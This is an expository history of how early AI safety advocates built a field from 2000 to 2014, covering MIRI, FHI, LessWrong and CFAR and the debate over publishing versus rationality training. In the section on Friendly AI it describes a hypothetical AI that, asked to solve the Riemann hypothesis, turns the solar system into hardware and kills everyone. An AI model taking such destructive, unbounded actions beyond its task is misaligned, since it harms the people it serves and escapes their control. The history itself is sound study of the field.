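# How early AI safety advocates tried to build a field: publishing in AI research or teaching rationality first

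## The problem of starting a field from almost nothing

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, especially if AI systems become more capable than the people who build them. Research teams at the large AI companies and at universities now work on it, but in 2000 almost nobody did. Over the next fourteen years, a small group of people, most of them in or around a non-profit called the Singularity Institute, looked for others who would work on the problem, and they disagreed about how to find them. Some wanted to publish the ideas in journals and present them at AI conferences. Some thought the advocates needed doctorates and university posts before anyone would listen. Others wanted to teach people to reason better first, hoping they would then see the problem for themselves.

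### What Friendly AI meant

The early name for the goal, Friendly AI, came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who was 21 when he published his first long treatment of it. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) applied the term to AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. Such a system is Friendly if its actions benefit people and do not harm them. The word describes behaviour and does not imply any particular mechanism, such as a copy of the human instinct for friendship.

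The definition also covers systems far above the human level, which pose most of the difficulty. The designer of a weak system can rely on its limits, but Yudkowsky ruled out any solution that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because it would work for a while and then fail completely. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain a very capable AI by force. The only remaining option was to build an AI whose goals were good and stayed good as it changed itself.

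One scenario Yudkowsky discussed became typical of the later literature. Someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and the AI, without malice, turns the whole solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone in the process. Yudkowsky observed that the story is effective only because every listener already knows the outcome is unfriendly, and he hoped that programmers could give an AI the same understanding.

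The problem seemed urgent because AI might improve very quickly. The statistician I. J. Good had used the phrase "intelligence explosion" for the idea that a sufficiently smart AI could rewrite itself, become smarter, and so get better at rewriting itself. Yudkowsky added that an AI could acquire more hardware and that transistors switch much faster than neurons. He concluded that AI might pass the human level and go far beyond it within a short time by human standards. If so, there would be little chance to correct its goals afterwards, so someone had to solve the problem in advance. The argument rested on general considerations, and in 2001 no system was anywhere near advanced enough to test it.

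### Why so few people were working on it

Even the founders of the Singularity Institute, which renamed itself MIRI in 2013, turned to safety only later. MIRI writes in its own history that its aim in 2000 was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In a note added to *The Plan to Singularity* after the institute opened, Yudkowsky wrote that a private research team would design a "seed AI", a program able to improve itself. This plan required money and a few programmers, but not a research field.

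Yudkowsky gave up that plan in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalled looking back at the designs he had proposed in 1997 and realising that, so far as they were coherent at all, they would have killed everyone. He decided to stop until he understood the problem. This lowered his standing among people trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can handle the full range of tasks a person can), who respected people who wrote code or were at least ready to. Most other AI researchers worked on narrow tasks because they did not know how to build anything general. Neither group had a place for someone who wanted to work out what a safe design would require before building one.

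The AGI builders argued that anyone who paused for safety would lose to a project that did not. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, made a more careful version of this argument in the comments under the same essay. He thought that a person working on Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things, and that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI. A less friendly commenter wrote that AI researchers ignored Yudkowsky because his method was "vague to the point of uselessness". Legg's objection was about the order of work, and someone who accepted that the problem was real could make it. Safety advocates could answer the other objection only by producing something that AI researchers recognised as research.

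Recognition came slowly. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook did not mention Friendly AI until its third edition, in December 2009.

### The organisations and the people

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. It was tiny for years. In May 2004 its email bulletin, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), introduced a new executive director and an advocacy director, and listed the donors for March and April in the same issue. Michael Vassar was president from 2009 to 2012 and did much of the networking. Luke Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and was executive director by November. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman worked there as researchers, and Salamon also recruited.

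The other early centre was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at the University of Oxford in 2005. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, FHI received a small part of a gift of over £70 million from the IT entrepreneur James Martin, and its share was enough to pay a few people for three years. FHI at first worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement. AI became a main research topic there in about 2010 and 2011, according to Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024).

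The ideas also spread through two public venues, the Singularity Summit and LessWrong. The Summit was an annual conference on AI and other future technologies that ran from 2006 to 2012. LessWrong was a community blog on rationality that Yudkowsky helped found in 2009. It grew out of Overcoming Bias, an FHI-supported blog that the economist Robin Hanson had started in 2006. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) put the Summit's attendance at about 1,000 and LessWrong's traffic at over 100,000 unique visitors a month. In 2012 the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which Salamon helped found, took over the institute's rationality training.

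Much of the outside scrutiny came from GiveWell, a charity evaluator founded in 2007, and especially from its co-founder Holden Karnofsky. GiveWell's later offshoot, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is now called Coefficient Giving. In *Singularity Summit*, an early GiveWell blog post, Karnofsky wrote that all he knew of the subject came from the rationality blogs LessWrong and Overcoming Bias and from talking to Vassar.

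### Three routes from an idea to researchers

Sandberg describes field-building as convincing other practitioners that a topic deserves study, showing that progress on it is possible, and then developing research agendas, organisations and funding. Early AI safety advocates disagreed mostly about how to convince other practitioners.

The rationality-first route grew out of trouble with recruiting. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the institute needed bright programmers, and mentioned a planned book on rationality as a way to attract talent. In *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes* he wrote that after years of bogging down he had turned explicitly to "the job of creating rationalists". He meant to reach general readers, who might come for essays on human reasoning and have no interest in AI. They would get better at weighing unfamiliar arguments and changing their minds,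 and some would then take Friendly AI seriously and give money or do research. Yudkowsky expected many to join other causes and did not mind, since people who had learned to reason through other causes would sometimes join his.

Muehlhauser (2012), in *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, turned the idea into a hiring procedure. The institute would find people with about the mathematical ability of an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist and train them in rationality and AI risk. It would then focus on the few who became deeply committed, pick the most altruistic, trustworthy and determined of them, and give them a three-month trial. Muehlhauser thought there might be close to zero people on Earth who already met all the criteria, which was why he wanted to train them. He did not estimate how many candidates would drop out at each step. One reader objected that recruits of high-school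 or college age would need another five or ten years before they could do basic research. Another replied that those years were the time to get them interested.

Publishing reaches people who already do research. A computer scientist or philosopher meets the argument in a journal, a conference or an academic book, judges it by the standards of the discipline, and can cite it. Some then reply, extend the work or give the problem to a student, and the institute need not hire any of them. Its staff tried this early. Yudkowsky wrote *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) for an academic volume on AGI, and in 2005 he contributed chapters to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited and which came out only in 2008. Such delays were one drawback. Another was that Yudkowsky, as he explains on his website, writes "extremely slowly in formal mode" and much faster on a blog.

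Busy listeners who cannot check an argument will often judge the speaker's credentials instead. A doctorate, a university post or a respected affiliation helps the same ideas get a hearing and makes it easier to find students, colleagues and grants. Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, introduced Yudkowsky as a man who "never attended college" and counted the autodidact's arrogance as part of his charm. In *Is That Your True Rejection?*, Yudkowsky reported that others dismissed his views on AI because he had no PhD, and that well-wishers told him to get one so that people would listen. He considered this a bad reason to get a PhD.

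FHI had academic credentials from the start. Its Oxford affiliation got its researchers a hearing, but they spent part of their time on work outside the subject they wanted to be heard on. In its early years, FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and it produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007. Sandberg recalls that the staff felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as such, and that they sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills.

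### All the routes at once, on half a million dollars a year

Hardly anyone argued for one route alone. Most people favoured a mixture and argued about the proportions, which mattered a good deal when the whole staff could fit in one house. In February 2011 Jasen Murray and others at the institute went through its activities with Karnofsky, who was considering what GiveWell should tell donors about it. Karnofsky's notes, with Murray's corrections, give this picture:

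| Who | Work in February 2011 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Vassar | Planning a "Persistent Problems Group", a panel of recognised experts to make sense of the research on topics such as nutrition | To show that skill at reasoning exists, and to earn credibility |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Turning the Sequences, his blog posts on human reasoning, into two books; attending an AGI conference | To spread rationality; to make contacts for a future Friendly AI team |
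| Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman | Getting the group's ideas published wherever in academia they might fit | Prestige and contact with other scholars |
| Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk | Papers and demonstrations for the same AGI conference | Prestige and contact with AI researchers |
| Jasen Murray | Running the Fellows programme, which brought in interesting people for a few months | Recruitment, some research and, through donations, most of its own cost |

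The institute spent about $500,000 a year. It had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky earned $80,000, Vassar $60,000 and Salamon $36,000. Murray, de Blanc and Rayhawk got room, board and $1,500 a month. The Fellows programme had begun similarly. In *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, Salamon (2009) described how 15 LessWrong readers had spent the previous summer in a big house in Santa Clara with whiteboards and projects on reducing existential risk.

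Four of the seven people in the table were trying to publish papers in academic venues, while the two best paid, Yudkowsky and Vassar, worked largely on projects about reasoning in general. Nobody was assigned to earn a doctorate or get a university post, although the staff told Karnofsky that they were seeking more prestigious affiliations. The staff also named theoretical work as one of their main activities, including how a program could keep rewriting itself without changing its goal. The table shows little of this work apart from what the fellows were doing.

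The *Strategic Plan* of August 2011 still combined research with building a community. Staff would look for researchers at universities and at programming and mathematics contests, recruit supporters through LessWrong, and publish more. They called the institute the only organisation dedicated to reducing catastrophic risks from AI. FHI hired its first technical AI safety researcher, Stuart Armstrong, in the same year, so the claim was fair only if "dedicated" meant working on nothing else. The institute also planned to hand rationality training to a separate organisation. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (October 2013), Muehlhauser said the institute concentrated on technical research partly because CFAR, FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes doing the most good with one's time and money, had taken over much of the other work.

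### Timeline, 2000 to 2014

Most of these dates come from the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and those for Oxford from Sandberg.

- **2000:** Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute (July).
- **2001:** Yudkowsky publishes *Creating Friendly AI* (June).
- **2002:** Yudkowsky abandons his earlier plans for building AI (late in the year).
- **2005:** The institute moves from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area (February). Bostrom founds FHI at Oxford.
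- **2006:** The first Singularity Summit takes place at Stanford (May). Hanson launches Overcoming Bias (November), where Yudkowsky starts writing the Sequences.
- **2008:** *Global Catastrophic Risks* appears.
- **2009:** LessWrong opens and Vassar announces his presidency (February). Yudkowsky finishes the Sequences (April).
- **2011:** FHI holds its first conference on AI (January). Karnofsky interviews the institute's staff (February). Muehlhauser becomes executive director (November).
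- **2012:** CFAR starts work as a separate organisation. Karnofsky publishes his review of the institute (May). The institute holds its first research workshop (November) and sells the Summit to Singularity University (December).
- **2013:** The institute becomes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (January). Muehlhauser (2013), in *MIRI's April newsletter*, reports its "relaunch" as a mathematics research institute, with a party for about 50 people.
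- **2014:** Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, which began as one chapter of a book on existential risk.

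## The argument for training people in rationality first

A charity that wants more AI safety researchers would not obviously start by teaching the public about errors in probability judgement. Yudkowsky and his colleagues gave their reasons for doing so in essays, posts and interviews between 2006 and 2011. Put together, they make an argument with five premises:

1. Nobody can run trial experiments on an intelligence explosion, so people have to catch their errors by reasoning.
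2. Ordinary biases lead people to dismiss the problem or to propose solutions that would fail.
3. The inferential distance, meaning the number of unfamiliar steps a listener must accept before the conclusion makes sense, is too long for one talk or paper.
4. People can learn to reason better.
5. Some of those who learn will choose to work on this problem.

In December 2011 a LessWrong reader asked whether the Singularity Institute should stick to AI. Muehlhauser replied in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that people cannot run a dozen experiments on an intelligence explosion and use the results to correct their wrong answers, so they have to overcome their biases and predict correctly beforehand. He added that even understanding the problem requires getting past common false beliefs, and that more people would be willing to support the work in a saner world.

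### Catching errors without experiments

Yudkowsky argued for the premise about experiments in *When Science Can't Help*, a post from May 2008. He described scientific method as a rule to test theories, with no guidance on which one to believe beforehand. That works well when a test is easy to run and a wrong guess does little harm, but some questions will matter a great deal later and have no practical test now. One of his examples was cryonics, the freezing of people at death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Nobody can yet revive a frozen mammal, so anyone deciding whether to sign up has to rely on argument. He also joked that, with some dangers, the result that refutes a theory is human extinction.

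His evidence came largely from his own past. At 18 he believed that consciousness came from closed timelike curves, paths through spacetime that loop back on themselves, hidden in quantum gravity. He had followed the rules of science he knew, and the theory even made a new prediction, that researchers would find coherent quantum states in tiny structures inside neurons. He could have spent ten years testing it and got a negative result without breaking any rule of science.

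His mistake about AI lasted longer. In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), Yudkowsky described growing up with a strong distrust of anyone who talked about the risks of technology. In about 1997 or 1998, he argued with fellow enthusiasts who thought it would be easy to defend against molecular nanotechnology, the engineering of machines at the scale of molecules. During that argument he first noticed that humanity's survival might be at stake, and he worked out that he had missed this because he was too attached to the benefits. Yet he still planned to build AI as fast as possible, now so that it would arrive before nanotechnology.

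By his own account, Yudkowsky was then well above average at the traditional rules of reasoning. But he had read nothing by psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman on systematic errors of judgement, and he had not studied probability theory as a standard for belief. *My Bayesian Enlightenment* (2008) describes how that changed. Yudkowsky came across some of the psychology on a web page and was so startled that he emailed the author to ask whether the experiments were real. Later he read the physicist E. T. Jaynes's textbook on probability, in which every legitimate method leads to the same answer. He decided to hold Friendly AI designs to a similar standard, which none of his old ideas came close to meeting, and accept only what he understood deeply enough to see that it could not be done any other way.

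This story has problems as evidence for a teaching programme. It is one man's memory about six years later, and he could not recall whether he read Jaynes before or after he saw his mistake. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he wrote that his "training as a rationalist" began only once he had seen the mistake, although he also credited the research on biases with advancing his thinking. He also concluded that even a lot of rationality may not be enough to start helping. If he was right, a few months of training might achieve very little. One commenter asked how far his past failures had lowered his confidence in his current thinking. The question was fair because he could not test his new conclusions about AI by experiment either.

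In *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*, another critic, a departing member of the site, complained that the Sequences praised evidence but drew firm conclusions about quantum physics and AI from thought experiments alone. The premise still holds in a narrow form. Nobody can rehearse an intelligence explosion and then try again, but researchers may be able to test parts of the problem, such as how a learning system's behaviour changes as it becomes more capable. The premise is therefore as good a reason to look for those parts as it is to reason carefully.

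### Biases that hide the problem

Yudkowsky (2006) made the fullest case for the premise about biases in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, a survey of psychological research drafted for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He offered several reasons why people might ignore a real danger. They judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, and nobody remembers a human extinction. They also respond weakly to scale. When researchers asked three groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, the average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People also look to each other for cues. In one experiment, 75% of people who were alone in a room reported smoke coming in under the door, but only 10% did so when two actors in the room ignored it. People often asked Yudkowsky why so few were working on the danger if it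 was real. He thought part of the answer might be that everyone was asking the same question.

Other biases produce bad solutions. When people were asked for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true answer, the answer fell outside the range 42.6% of the time instead of the expected 2%. People also find a story more believable as it gains detail, although each added detail can only make it less probable. A safety plan that needs seven things to go right, each with a 90% chance, has only about a 48% chance of working if the seven are independent. When Yudkowsky asked people who hoped to build AGI how they would make it friendly, many invented an answer on the spot, and no two answers matched. He also faulted his own thinking. He had once put a 90% chance on AI arriving between 2005 and 2025, with the probability peaking in 2018, and by 2006 he called that forecast gibberish.

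None of these experiments was about AI, and the same biases can lead people to exaggerate its danger. A detailed story of an AI takeover is less probable than a vague one, and films have made such stories easy to imagine. Yudkowsky complained that journalists cited the *Terminator* films as though they were documentaries.

Bias also doesn't explain every refusal to get involved. In a February 2011 exchange with the institute, published by Open Philanthropy (2011), GiveWell's side agreed that unfriendly AI could threaten humanity's existence, but doubted that the institute's work would help. It noted that the people who ought to know better mostly ignored the arguments or disagreed with them, which either bias or weak arguments could explain. Yudkowsky's own rule was to show that someone had the facts wrong before discussing their psychology, which for AI researchers meant arguing about AI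 first.

His essay also supports a narrower programme than the one he later built. "There should be a curriculum for people like ourselves", he wrote, meaning people who already studied existential risks. He wanted the same people to understand both biases and the field. A specialist could learn about biases in mid-career, without needing a public movement first.

### More steps than one talk can hold

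The idea of inferential distance comes from *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, which Yudkowsky posted in October 2007. A biologist can tell a physicist that evolution is the simplest explanation, and the physicist will find this persuasive, because physicists have learned from the history of their field to value simplicity. Someone without that background hears a mildly interesting remark and wonders why the biologist is so sure of it. The biologist then decides that the listener is an idiot. Yudkowsky recommended starting from what the audience already accepts and supplying every step. He guessed that people underestimate the distance because their ancestors lived in small bands where everyone had the same background knowledge, but the premise does not depend on that guess.

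The case for Friendly AI involves several such steps, from AI surpassing the human level to the difficulty of correcting its goals afterwards. To see why Friendly AI should take priority over more familiar causes, the listener also needs some idea of how bad people's intuitions are about large numbers.

Yudkowsky spoke on biases and giant risks at the 2009 Singularity Summit, and The New Atlantis (2009) summed up his opening as "how stupid people are". The reporter called his example of the conjunction fallacy ridiculous. This fallacy is the error of finding a detailed story more probable than a simpler one that it includes. The reporter objected that plausible does not mean probable, so people might be answering a different question. Psychologists had already considered this objection. In one follow-up, 125 students bet real money on sequences of die rolls, and 65% picked a sequence even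 though a shorter one on the list had to come up whenever it did. Yudkowsky's essay describes that experiment, but the reporter's objection suggests that the talk did not address the point well enough, if at all.

Yudkowsky said the institute grew faster and attracted more interesting people once he started explaining the basics. The timing fits, but the Summit started in the same year as his blog posts, so it may also have contributed to the growth.

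An idea far from what people already believe needs a long explanation, but a book, a university course or a series of private conversations could provide it without a course in general reasoning. When asked what the institute would do with $100 million, Muehlhauser said his bet was that its staff would argue for the mission in person to the world's top mathematicians, AI researchers, physicists and formal philosophers, and pay those they convinced to work on it. He did not mention training them in rationality first. The institute may have blogged to a general audience partly because it could not afford to do this.

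### Whether people learn, and where they go

Yudkowsky's survey of biases contains some of the best early evidence on teaching, and it is mixed. In one experiment, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true answer. After researchers gave them feedback on their scores and explained overconfidence at length, the share of true answers outside their ranges fell from 34% to 19%, still more than nine times the 2% it should have been. In another study, a simple warning about hindsight bias made almost no difference. Among people who knew that a flood had happened, 57% judged a city negligent for failing to foresee it, compared with 56% of those who were also told to avoid hindsight bias. Practice with feedback seems to help more than advice, though neither experiment shows that the gain lasts or carries over to a subject like AI, where feedback is scarce. CFAR's workshops later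 tested the premise more directly.

Yudkowsky's 2009 post *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes* proposed that different causes share the work of teaching rationality. Atheists and campaigners for legal marijuana also gain when people face uncomfortable facts, so each movement could teach a little general reasoning. For this to work, each would have to keep quiet about its own cause for long stretches, even if its members thought it the best cause ever. The post said little about how many people who learned to reason better would then choose AI as their cause.

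Yudkowsky expected this restraint to help. The incoming president of an organisation he did not name had told him that the organisation had little luck with "This is the best thing you can do", while the X Prize Foundation, which runs technology competitions, did very well with "Here is a cool thing you can do". He also thought, without offering data, that donors draw on separate mental accounts, so hearing about a second cause might raise the total they gave. If a group took recruits from the common pool and never mentioned the other causes, he suggested, shared teaching materials could leave that group out.

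The mathematician John Baez interviewed Yudkowsky at length in 2010, after deciding to leave his old research on quantum gravity and category theory. In the LessWrong discussion *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer Parts 2 and 3*, he wrote that the interview had helped him decide against conventional environmentalism and in favour of something new that used his mathematics. So the conversation influenced an able mathematician's career, but it did not bring him to AI.

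A few people had already chosen to work on AI, so there was little doubt that some would. It was harder to know whether enough would do so, for the money and time spent, to make the training more effective than approaching mathematicians and computer scientists directly. None of the advocates gave a figure for this.

### Skill, filter or support

People who defended rationality training often had different benefits in mind, and each claimed benefit needs its own evidence. The training could make people better at thinking about AI. It could attract people already suited to the work, whether or not they learned anything. Or it could win donors and sympathisers who would never do research.

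| Version | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Building skill | Trained people do better than similar untrained people on hard questions with known answers, and later in research |
| Filtering | Good researchers arrive through the essays or courses whom other recruiting would have missed |
| Winning supporters | Readers give money, time or goodwill that they would not have given otherwise |

The success of former students alone cannot show whether the training gave them skill or filtered for people who already had it, because people who read long essays on probability for pleasure were probably unusual to begin with. A fair test would take equally promising applicants, admit some by lottery and compare the two groups later. Muehlhauser's path looks more like filtering. He was already very interested in rationality before he found LessWrong, and the argument about an intelligence explosion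 then convinced him that rationality mattered more than he had thought. This is nearly the reverse of the planned order, in which training in rationality would lead people to worry about AI.

Muehlhauser also wrote that Yudkowsky had posted open problems in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, on the blog. Readers proposed solutions, and the work continued in a workshop and on a mailing list. This shows that the blog could attract people able to contribute, though the posts that attracted them were about a technical subject as well as reasoning.

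Fundraising offered some evidence that teaching rationality could win general support. Yudkowsky had written *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction that teaches reasoning through its plot. Muehlhauser, who had not expected it to have such an effect, credited it with perhaps a quarter or a fifth of the money raised in the institute's matching drive of summer 2011. Some of those donors might have given anyway, but the novel had probably reached people whom a technical paper would not.

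Skill-building also depends on more premises than filtering does. It needs all five, and if each has an independent 80% chance of being true, the whole argument has about a 33% chance. Filtering does not require people to learn anything, and dropping that premise raises the figure to 41%. The percentages are only illustrative, but they show why filtering is easier to defend. However, filtering has a weakness that Yudkowsky described in another setting, where a company recruiter remembers the good people he hired and never sees how the rejected candidates turned out. Similarly, the institute could count the people whom the Sequences attracted but not the able researchers who read a few posts and left.

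### Objections and replies

One LessWrong reader who liked the rationality work objected that people gave to the institute for AI research and related activities such as the Summit, while the vast majority of people who learn to reason better will do nothing connected with AI. Muehlhauser answered that the training had attracted and improved a community that helped with AI. But he accepted that many people did not see the connection, and said that moving the training to a separate organisation, the future CFAR, would let donors support either one. The split made it clear what donors were paying for, but it was not evidence that money spent on rationality helped with AI.

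The same reader feared that tying the singularity to rationality was more likely to discredit rationality than to make the singularity respectable, since many atheists and sceptics regarded the singularity as another fringe belief. Yudkowsky's 2009 post contains a partial answer, which is to discuss reasoning in general venues and move arguments over which cause deserves priority to specialised forums. But the Sequences included his views on AI, so newcomers who came for the material on biases also encountered the cause. If AI had been left out, recruits might have felt misled when they found out what the teaching was for.

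A third worry is that "more rational" comes to mean "agrees with us". If bias explains why people dismiss AI risk, then a student's doubts can look like a failure to learn, and the teacher can count every step towards the teacher's own opinion as progress. Yudkowsky knew that learning about bias could make people reason worse. He cited experiments by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge on political arguments, which found that the best-informed people were more prone to bias because they had more arguments to use against views they disliked. He advised people to check their own beliefs at least as hard as other people's. That depends on good will. It is safer to score students on questions that have known answers and nothing to do with AI, because a student could then do very well and still think the institute was wrong.

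The last objection, that expert researchers already reason well, bears most directly on the choice between teaching and publishing. If it is right, it makes more sense to bring the problem to these researchers than to train newcomers. A commenter called poke argued that scientists spend much of their time learning to form good hypotheses, even if textbook accounts of science omit this. Yudkowsky replied in *Do Scientists Already Know This Stuff?* (2008) that he saw no sign of such training. He cited Roger Penrose, a world-class physicist who still believed that quantum gravity caused consciousness, much as Yudkowsky had at 18. He also doubted that scientists who described life in 2050 in fine detail for the media had ever heard of the conjunction fallacy.

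His survey of biases includes stronger evidence than these examples. Seven internationally known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail, and each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer. None of the ranges contained it, so expertise does not guarantee good judgement about one's own uncertainty.

That does not mean the Sequences would have helped. When LessWrong reposted the essay as *[SEQ RERUN] Do Scientists Already Know This Stuff?*, a commenter argued that the formal version of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler theories, was useless to working scientists because in general nobody can compute it. Another LessWrong reader thought scientists learn which kinds of hypothesis deserve attention, but mostly by example and within one subfield, so the skill transfers poorly to others. On that view, an AI researcher's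 habits would be reliable on ordinary AI problems but less reliable on systems that did not yet exist.

A commenter in *Best career models for doing research?* had the impression that most LessWrong readers had the opposite gap and did not know what progress researchers had made in statistical machine learning, the branch of AI those readers presumably cared about most. Yudkowsky had made a similar point about physics in 2006, when he doubted that an expert on biases who could not read the equations could check physicists' work. A newcomer who started with rationality would still have to learn AI.

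## How rationality was taught and what was measured

Yudkowsky first taught rationality in writing, through a series of posts that kept growing because each explanation required others. Tom Chivers, a journalist who wrote a book about the rationalists, described the process in a 2020 article for UnHerd. To show that AI would not think like people, Yudkowsky first had to show that people do not think quite rationally, which meant explaining what rational thought would be. He spent a month writing about two dozen posts on evolution before one fairly minor post that used an analogy about AI goals. The posts, known as the Sequences, came to about a million words, and the book edition, *Rationality*, has about 600,000.

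Yudkowsky taught epistemic rationality, which means forming beliefs that match the facts, together with instrumental rationality, which means choosing the actions most likely to get you what you want. The argument for training future AI safety researchers relied mostly on the epistemic kind, because these researchers would have to judge machines that nobody had built. The instrumental kind is easier to teach and measure, since students soon find out whether their plans worked.

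### Forty hours of reading

At 250 words a minute, reading 600,000 words takes 40 hours, a full working week, while a 10,000-word paper takes 40 minutes. A professor who wonders whether AI risk deserves any attention has to commit to that week of reading before knowing if the argument is any good.

The professor may reject after 40 minutes an argument that would have been convincing after 40 hours, because of inferential distance. But the argument did not need 40 hours. Chivers says his book gets most of the key ideas across in 80,000 words, which take a little over five hours to read.

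The Sequences take so long to read that finishing them is a test of commitment, and the institute did not have to interview anyone to use it. People who finished had shown patience with long arguments and an interest in the subject, but not that they could prove a theorem or build a learning system. The test also excludes people for bad reasons, because a doctoral student with a thesis due may care just as much and not have 40 hours to spare. It probably favours readers who already agree with the author, since few people finish 600,000 words by someone they think is wrong.

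From 2009, LessWrong readers could argue with the posts, write their own and meet in person, all for free. CFAR later gave some standard psychological questionnaires on rational thinking to people at a LessWrong meetup, and they scored close to the maximum. The site may have taught them to think this way, or it may have attracted people who already did. Either way, CFAR needed harder tests, because people who scored that high had little room to improve on these.

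### A novel and a house full of fellows

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* was free too, and required only Yudkowsky's time from the institute. In it, a scientist raises Harry, who investigates magic by experiment. Muehlhauser did not explain how he had estimated the novel's share of the summer 2011 donations. He said it had also brought several valuable new people into the community. That is very few for such a popular story, but it mattered to an institute with such a small staff.

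The Visiting Fellows programme took far fewer people and gave them much more attention. In *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, Salamon asked for people who got things done, seriously aspired to rationality and cared passionately about reducing existential risk. The institute paid for room and board, and for the flight if necessary. Fellows learned mainly by living and working with the staff. Salamon wrote that being with this group had felt like learning to think.

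One of the 15 participants in the first summer programme, a software developer from Sweden, spent five weeks of holiday there. The developer worked on the Singularity Summit website, on papers with Shulman and another colleague, and on a web tool that took people's probability estimates for future events and calculated what followed from them. The developer returned later that year to look for a programming job nearby, partly to earn money to donate. Another participant returned as a volunteer and wrote academic papers, among other things. The programme produced work, donations and some research, but nobody tested whether the fellows reasoned better when they left.

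By early 2011 the programme cost about $15,000 a month, according to Karnofsky's notes. Over a full year that would be $180,000, more than a third of what the institute spent. Donations covered most of this, but some of the donors might have given anyway.

In response to the call, several readers said that an older page by Yudkowsky, on what it would take to program a Friendly AI, had convinced them that the institute had no use for anyone who wasn't a genius. Yudkowsky agreed that the page needed updating. He added that Salamon and others could work with a much wider range of people than he could.

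In the same discussion, an 18-year-old who had dropped out of high school asked which skills to develop. Salamon put rationality first, ahead of mathematics, physics or programming. She reasoned that people who take large, abstract dangers seriously but weigh evidence badly can do more harm than if they had ignored those dangers.

### From summer camp to separate organisation

Murray ended that version of the fellowship in March 2011 and planned a "Rationality Bootcamp" from early June to mid-August. Training was now the main purpose. At the end of the summer Murray resigned to pursue a business opportunity related to making people more effective.

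The staff called the separate organisation in their August 2011 strategic plan "Rationality Org". Yudkowsky was helping to set it up and meant to return to AI full-time once it existed. Until then, the rationality-first route left the institute's best-known thinker on Friendly AI with only part of his time for that subject, a drawback that did not appear in any budget.

Salamon, Julia Galef and Michael "Valentine" Smith started the work inside the institute, and it became CFAR. In October 2012 CFAR had no money and little idea where to get any, so its founders designed a workshop that could pay for itself. About 25 people came to a large house for four or five days of classes, exercises in pairs and long conversations, at a price of $3,900. By late 2013 a workshop near San Francisco was making about $25,000 before rent and salaries. CFAR's fixed costs were about $40,000 a month, so it still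 needed donors.

The first workshops suited only people who had already read the Sequences. Later ones also worked for newcomers, including a local politician, a police officer and a Spanish teacher. By the end of 2013 CFAR had about 350 alumni, among them scientists, engineers, company founders and some exceptionally gifted high-school students from a separate summer programme. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and Singularity Institute donor, pledged to pay for about 20 Estonian prizewinners in mathematics and science to attend each year for five years. This was a direct way to reach mathematical talent without requiring 40 hours of reading first.

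### Three techniques

In one of CFAR's simplest exercises, participants choose an important problem they have been putting up with, set a timer for five minutes, and spend the whole time trying to solve it. Some problems turn out to be hard, but participants find that they had never sat down to think about others.

Another class, on the "inner simulator", taught people to notice the difference between what they say they believe and what they actually expect. Someone planning to give their mother a potted plant, for example, would picture her face as she unwrapped it instead of asking themselves whether it was a good present. If they imagined a polite smile, they expected her not to like it much, whatever they would have said. To test a plan in the same way, they would imagine that three months had passed and the project had failed, notice what seemed to have gone wrong, and change the plan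 to deal with it. They would repeat this until a failure would surprise them.

The third technique is the trigger-action plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention. A person ties a small, definite action to an event they are sure to notice. "I will exercise more" has no trigger, so it might become "when I put my coffee cup in the sink, I will put on my running shoes." The action takes a few seconds, and the person rehearses it mentally several times. In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, CFAR's main report on its participants, Keys cites research in which the technique helped people less if they felt that others expected them to be perfect.

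With all three, you find out fairly soon whether they helped. *Thoughts on the January CFAR workshop*, a participant's account, reports the insight that epistemic rationality can be about much smaller questions than the existence of God. People can practice on small questions, but learning to predict how a parent will react to a present does not necessarily make someone better at predicting how a superhuman AI will behave.

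### What changed after a workshop

Some people doubted the practical benefits of studying rationality soon after LessWrong began. In April 2009 Scott Alexander, who became one of the site's best-known writers, posted *Extreme Rationality: It's Not That Great*. He thought ordinary good sense was useful but doubted that formal study of rationality on top of it made people noticeably more successful.

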